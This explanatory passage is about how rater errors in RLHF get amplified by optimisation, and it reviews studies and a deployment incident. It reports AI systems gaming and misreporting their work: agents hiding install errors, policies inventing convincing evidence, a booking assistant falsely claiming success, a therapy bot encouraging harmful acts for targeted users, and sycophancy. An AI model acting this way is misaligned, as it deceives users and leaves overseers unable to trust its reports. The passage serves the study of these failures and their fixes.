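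Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose the raters recognise 90% of invented citations and correctly score them at −1, but are impressed by the other 10% and score them at 3. They are now wrong about only one reference answer in a thousand, and on average they rate invented citations below other answers. Weak optimisation at $\beta = 5$ reduces invented citations from 1% to 0.9% of answers, but stronger optimisation at $\beta = 0.5$ raises them to 21%. A trial with weak optimisation could therefore suggest that training suppresses a behaviour that stronger optimisation would amplify.

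Shapira and colleagues also show how much fitting error it would take to hide a rater's bias. They measure bias on pairs with one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, by averaging the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. The reward model is certain to score agreement higher on average if this bias exceeds

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting those choices, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of 2 percentage points, a bias of 0.22 is enough. Raters who choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on every such pair have a bias of 0.41. A more accurate reward model lowers this threshold, so it reflects smaller biases.

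To test the amplification step, they used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports their account of optimisation, but one can't tell from the scores whether the preference for agreement came from the raters or from fitting the reward models.

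### Standards that change between rounds

A rater whose standards drift creates concept shift, and importance weighting then fails for another reason. The rater's preference probability no longer cancels, and the correct weight has an extra factor:

$$W \times \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}$$

Suppose raters once preferred invented citations to a plain answer 27% of the time but now do so 88% of the time. Reweighting would then have to multiply the weight of old pairs in which they chose the invented citations by about 3.3 (88/27). Developers cannot compute this factor without new ratings, which reweighting is supposed to make unnecessary.

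Relabelling records the raters' new standard, but pooling old and new ratings mixes the two standards. Suppose raters judged 1,000 pairs from the reference policy before the change and 1,000 pairs from the $\beta = 0.5$ policy after it. The pool contains about 18 old and 221 new comparisons between a plain answer and one with invented citations. Together they imply a score of about 1.6 for invented citations, which is between the raters' old value of −1 and their new value of 2.

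*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long periods of stressful or distressing work might cause raters' preferences between responses to drift. This is a hypothesis, and the paper offers no measurements. If it is right, raters working under the same conditions could drift together, and the usual checks on agreement between raters would miss it. Repeating the same kind of comparison in each batch, as Stiennon and colleagues did, would be a better test for drift, although it would not reveal a fixed mistake.

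### Outcomes the rater cannot see

Some raters make mistakes because they lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent does. The rater forms a belief about what happened and rates the agent by its expected value under that belief:

$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,q(s')$$

Here $s$ is what actually happened, $o(s)$ is what the rater saw, and $B$ is the probability the rater gives to each possible explanation $s'$. The rater has the right values and applies them consistently, but must give the same rating to two outcomes that look the same. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF provably maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to this rater.

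In one example, an agent is asked to install software and a rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failed one.

Suppose, for example, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 2, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. The rater believes that an empty log results from a hidden failure 20% of the time and a skipped installation 80% of the time, so the rater gives an empty log −0.4.

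| What the agent does | Average rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | −0.4 | 0 |
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.8 | 0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Collecting new ratings or reading the log more carefully wouldn't help, because the log is empty when a failure is hidden.

Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that any such failure takes at least one of two forms. The highest-rated policy gets higher ratings than an optimal policy but has lower true value, so its average rater error, $h - q$, must be higher. This error is the rater's average overestimation of outcomes minus the average underestimation. One form, which they call deceptive inflation, is an increase in overestimation, as with the agent that hides errors. The other, which they call overjustification, is a decrease in underestimation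 at the expense of true value, as when an agent prints a long, unwanted log to prove that it installed the software.

A rater who learns about the agent's habits can avoid this mistake. If the rater knew that the agent always installs the software and hides errors, they would rate an empty log −2, and the strategy's average rating would fall to its true value of 0. More generally, the gap between the average rating and the true value disappears if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, although this is probably unrealistic. The ratings improve because the rater's rule changes, so relabelling would pick up the improvement, but reweighting old ratings would keep the earlier mistake.

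Developers could instead try to correct for the rater's beliefs, but even knowing those beliefs exactly may not be enough. An empty log would also get −0.4 if a hidden failure were worth +2 and skipping were worth −1, since $0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.4$. The ratings can't rule out these values, under which hiding errors would be good. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed to find the best policy, accounting for the rater's beliefs led to it in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth, where the ratings left this kind of ambiguity.

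### When rater errors average out

Collecting more ratings averages out the ordinary disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model represents as probabilities, but it only partly removes the error from raters who sometimes press the wrong button. If they reverse 20% of their choices at random, a response that should win 73% of comparisons wins 64%, and its reward lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.57 however many ratings the developers collect. The ranking stays the same, but the policy learns more slowly or stops closer to the reference policy. If the raters were otherwise accurate, true quality in the three-answer example would be about 0.23 at $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 0.42, and a weaker KL penalty could recover most of the difference.

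Errors that depend on the response don't average out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares them with errors that are independent of the response in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and the result is the reward. There is no fitted reward model, and the program checks every new response. The method amounts to continuous relabelling with no fitting error, so any remaining error comes from the checker.

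*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which two language models were trained to add and subtract decimals, with errors introduced into an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did more damage. The share of correct answers was 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start, but with "python" it wrote code-like text and made up the output.

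The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to the final policy. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted them on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse final policy, probably because the one-sided errors pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

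Rare mistakes did not always become common during training, either. When a rare trigger phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, it usually became rarer. One likely reason is that this checker gives a correct answer the same reward as an answer with the trigger, whereas the raters in the three-answer example scored invented citations above every good answer. Policy training is also slow to reinforce rare responses, as Shang and colleagues showed.

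Even random errors can make training fail if there are enough of them. Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

Adding more raters helps less if their errors are correlated. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 raters reduce random error only about as much as 9 independent raters would. Adding raters does not reduce any bias they all share.

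### Finding out which error is responsible

Developers can locate the fault by measuring both kinds of error on the current policy's responses. They can measure fitting error by comparing the reward model's predictions with fresh ratings, and rater error by comparing those ratings with a stronger check, such as ratings from experts with more time, software tests or a known answer.

| Reward model and fresh ratings | Fresh ratings and stronger check | Likely fault | What to change |
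|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Agree | Reward model | Collect more ratings of current responses |
| Agree | Disagree | Rater | Improve the ratings before collecting more |
| Disagree | Disagree | Both | Improve the ratings first, since the errors may cancel |
| Agree | Agree | Neither that these checks can detect | Repeat as the policy changes |

Both measurements need current responses because the old ones may rarely show the mistake. In the three-answer example, the mistaken raters would prefer the answer with invented citations in only about 12 more of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy than an accurate expert would. With pairs from the $\beta = 0.5$ policy, the difference would be about 235. Similarly, in one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers that an automatic checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger.

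The stronger check has to supply whatever the rater lacked. An expert who reads the same empty log is no more able to notice a hidden failure, but access to the computer itself would show whether one had occurred. Experts given more time could look up the citations, but they might still share some of the raters' other mistakes.

Expert judgments can also help correct a rater. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of expert judgments to estimate which of a non-expert's labels most reduce agreement with the expert. The method then adjusts the non-expert's labelling strategy, which the experiment represents as a set of weights. The expert judgments add information that the original rater didn't have, which collecting more of the same ratings would not do.

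If using the accurate checker on every response is impractical, occasional use may be enough for milder mistakes. When Egashira and colleagues used it on one training step in ten, models that would otherwise have stalled mostly recovered. Where the faulty checker had caused collapse, they had to use the accurate one on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to give correct answers along with it.

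Developers who know which behaviour the raters overvalue can penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues show that when training would make a behaviour more common than it was under the reference policy, the smallest penalty that prevents the increase is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.5$, subtracting 1.77 from the score of every answer with invented citations would return them to 1% of answers and raise true quality from 0.056 to 0.41. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect invented citations that doesn't depend on the raters. The detector can also make mistakes, and the policy may learn to exploit those instead.

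## Evidence that raters err on the outputs optimisation produces

The 2019 summarisers that learned to copy can't show whether policy training makes raters less reliable, because the raters' judgments already differed from the researchers' at the start. A later study checked people's judgments against an independent standard before and after policy training.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

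*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model reads a long passage, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. People working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test in a set that averages 34 tests.

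The researchers trained policies with 7 billion parameters against three rewards. Two were reward models for question answering. One had learned from people's ratings of answers and arguments on the same kind of task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. The third reward was for programming, where the researchers lacked enough human ratings to fit a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests.

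People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which policy had produced them. The 35 question-answering raters had three minutes and could consult the passage. The 10 programming raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgments wrong, before and after |
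|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the policy trained with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted. It includes only questions that both policies got wrong, so harder questions after training can't explain its increase.

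Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors either. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Question-answering raters used the full three minutes for both policies. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained policy's outputs, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

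The original policy's wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option and then switching to the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. Made-up economic statistics in one argument persuaded a rater to agree. The trained policy's programs had more complicated structures, which led raters to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs could pass all of them. In one comparison, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original policy's passed 58.3%, yet only the original policy's program tended to fail a rater's first test.

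Relabelling these outputs would have added many wrong labels to the training data. In the first setting, raters misjudged the trained policy's outputs more than half the time. Wen and colleagues stopped after one round of training, so they did not test a reward model fitted to those judgments.

The programming results also help separate the two kinds of error. The training reward predicted a rater's judgments almost as well as another rater could (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so fresh ratings could correct little. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' judgments at only 0.49. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the policy became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

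### Stories that the models never saw

The question-answering results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that both question-answering reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument when scoring answers, not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

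The policy also saw only a small part of each story, because the code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. In their reruns, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A policy that cannot find the right answer can still raise its score by arguing better for a guess.

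They then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full story, a newer model that could read it, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full story.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as a deliberate imitation of real raters, who also have limited information. But the published paper didn't mention it and described the training as standard practice. The critics see the truncation as a bug that a developer would normally fix.

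This criticism affects the explanation for the policy's behaviour more than the measurements of the raters. Raters who could consult the passage did accept more wrong answers after the policy was trained. But the reward model never received the passage, which added a large source of fitting error. Fresh ratings could not have taught it to check answers against the passage.

The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. Its code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment or the task-specific question-answering one, and they did not repeat any of the human judgments. Their rerun shows that a better setup can make the policy more accurate, but not how often people would accept the remaining wrong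 answers.

They also don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They consider feedback from a chatbot's users riskier than feedback from paid raters, and Carroll had already studied the risk from user feedback in simulation.

### Users whom a policy can manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the users rated conversations with the latest policy, and the researchers trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns directly from responses marked good or bad, so there was no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

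Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for being supportive, so the policy learned to encourage them.

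Williams and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether the policy's behaviour was harmful, whereas the earlier experiments with simulated raters treated the feedback as the truth. This let them see rater error grow while the ratings stayed fresh.

They also tested a population in which most users gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave that advice only to them. Those descriptions implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the policy learned to target these users even without such an obvious clue.

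The three-answer example shows how training can greatly increase invented citations for a small minority of users even as the overall rate falls. Suppose 2% of users value invented citations at 2, and the other 98% correctly value them at −1. If the policy can't tell the two groups apart, their pooled preferences imply a score of about −0.94, and at $\beta = 0.5$ invented citations fall from 1% of answers to about 0.1%. If the policy can tell them apart, the susceptible users get invented citations 25.9% of the time and the others almost never get them. Across all users, invented citations still fall to 0.6% of answers, so a developer who checked only the overall rate would miss the increase among susceptible users.

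Standard tests missed the problem in the experiment too. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained policy scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the mix.

Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, although in some settings the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy then more often steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

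Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. Their result shows what policy training can do if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. Paid raters are also harder to target, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge a response, so only tactics that work on raters in general will increase its reward. Raters who converse with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are an exception, since their messages can reveal something about them.

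### Feedback from the users of deployed chatbots

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

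Outdated ratings alone are a poor explanation for this failure. Users rate the deployed model's responses, which are probably closer to the next version's than a supervised model's would be. Training on those ratings can still move the policy away from the rated responses, but OpenAI also gave the finished update to a small group of users before release, and their feedback on its outputs was favourable. More feedback of this kind would have given the developers the same reassurance.

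Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because its other tests and the users' reactions were positive. Within days, further signs, including user feedback, convinced the company that the release had been a mistake. The users' first reactions had agreed with the training reward but not with the stronger check. In the diagnostic comparison described earlier, this pattern suggests that the rater was at fault. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

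It is less clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said only, as an "early assessment", that each change "may have played a part". Its account includes no results from removing one change at a time. The added reward could have done harm by favouring agreeable answers, by reducing the weight of the other rewards, or both. OpenAI also did not report how accurately the reward predicted users' ratings, so fitting error may have contributed. The episode does show that users can respond well to new outputs that the developer soon judges unacceptable.

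*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test on a deployed chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users would leave a "Love" reaction, then randomly assigned users to a baseline policy or to one of two policies trained with moderate or heavy weight on this prediction. Each policy received at least a million prompts. The more weight the prediction had, the more Love reactions the policy received, so the reward model correctly predicted the direction of the change in users' responses to the new outputs.

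But the policy with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The overall rate of Love reactions doesn't show whether users rewarded those endings, so either the feedback or the reward model could be at fault. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. Unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and literally true but misleading statements also became more common in the marketplace setting.

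### Raters whose judgment may shift under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that stressful work could make raters' preferences drift, also trace how such a drift would reach the policy. They suppose that a fraction $f$ of the ratings comes from people under strain, and that strain changes their probability of preferring one response to another by $\delta$. If the probability is otherwise $p_0$, the pooled ratings show

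$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a response that immediately validates the user's feelings, and it affects a fifth of the ratings. Ratings that would have split evenly between that response and an alternative now split 53 to 47 in its favour. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the validating response's reward is then 0.12 higher. At the optimum of KL-penalised training, this difference multiplies the odds of producing the validating response rather than the alternative by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is 1.27 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 11 at $\beta = 0.05$.

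New ratings collected under the same conditions would contain the same 3-point shift. If the developers also moved the KL anchor after each round, the odds would grow by the same factor every time. At $\beta = 0.5$, four rounds would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

This calculation uses illustrative numbers, and no one has measured the size of the effect in real systems. Most of the evidence for strain comes from people who label violent or abusive content, and there is little direct evidence about people who rank responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could carry over when workers move between the two jobs, or arise in ranking itself when prompts involve abuse or self-harm.

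A proposed audit, which developers or outsiders could run on a model's responses, would check, for instance, how soon a response offers validation and how much of it comes before any practical advice. A planned pilot compares three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, from successive stages of training. The pilot can test whether the measurements are reliable, but attributing a pattern to strained raters would require records of individual raters or an experiment that changes their working conditions. The concern also applies to automated raters. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so any bias towards validation in its ratings could have passed to Tulu 3 without a person being involved.

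### Helping raters judge better

One remedy is to give raters more time. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their results don't show how much longer raters would have needed. But the raters behind their task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the policy trained on it still misled people. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that those raters could not read the whole story either, so the extra time may not have helped them much.

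Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several other forms of help at Google DeepMind. People used web searches to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several raters was right 80.6% of the time, so part of the error averaged out. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

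The fact-checker was less reliable when its repeated attempts at the same sentence disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to human raters raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Also showing the raters the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the 280 sentences.

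Showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters rely on it too much. As raters gained experience, even the search results stopped helping, and the more directive forms of assistance made raters less accurate. The overreliance matters for model-written critiques, because a persuasive critique can mislead a rater just as a persuasive answer can. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an earlier model that wrote critiques, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

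Some people may be better suited to this work than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors in machine-suggested labels. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making raters more sceptical would improve their accuracy.

Developers can also reserve their best raters for the judgments most likely to be wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested this on questions about medical images, where GPT-4o had labelled 69.85% of the examples correctly and people could check 30.15% of all examples. Checking a random selection raised accuracy to 78.89%. Having GPT-4o criticise its own labels and sending the most doubtful ones to people raised it to 86.87%, because people then saw 160 errors instead of 85. These figures assume that people corrected every error they saw, and the original labels came from a model, so the gain could be smaller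 when experts audit human ratings.

An audit of this kind depends on a critic that can recognise the mistakes, including new ones that policy training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, such a detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The detector did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained policy.
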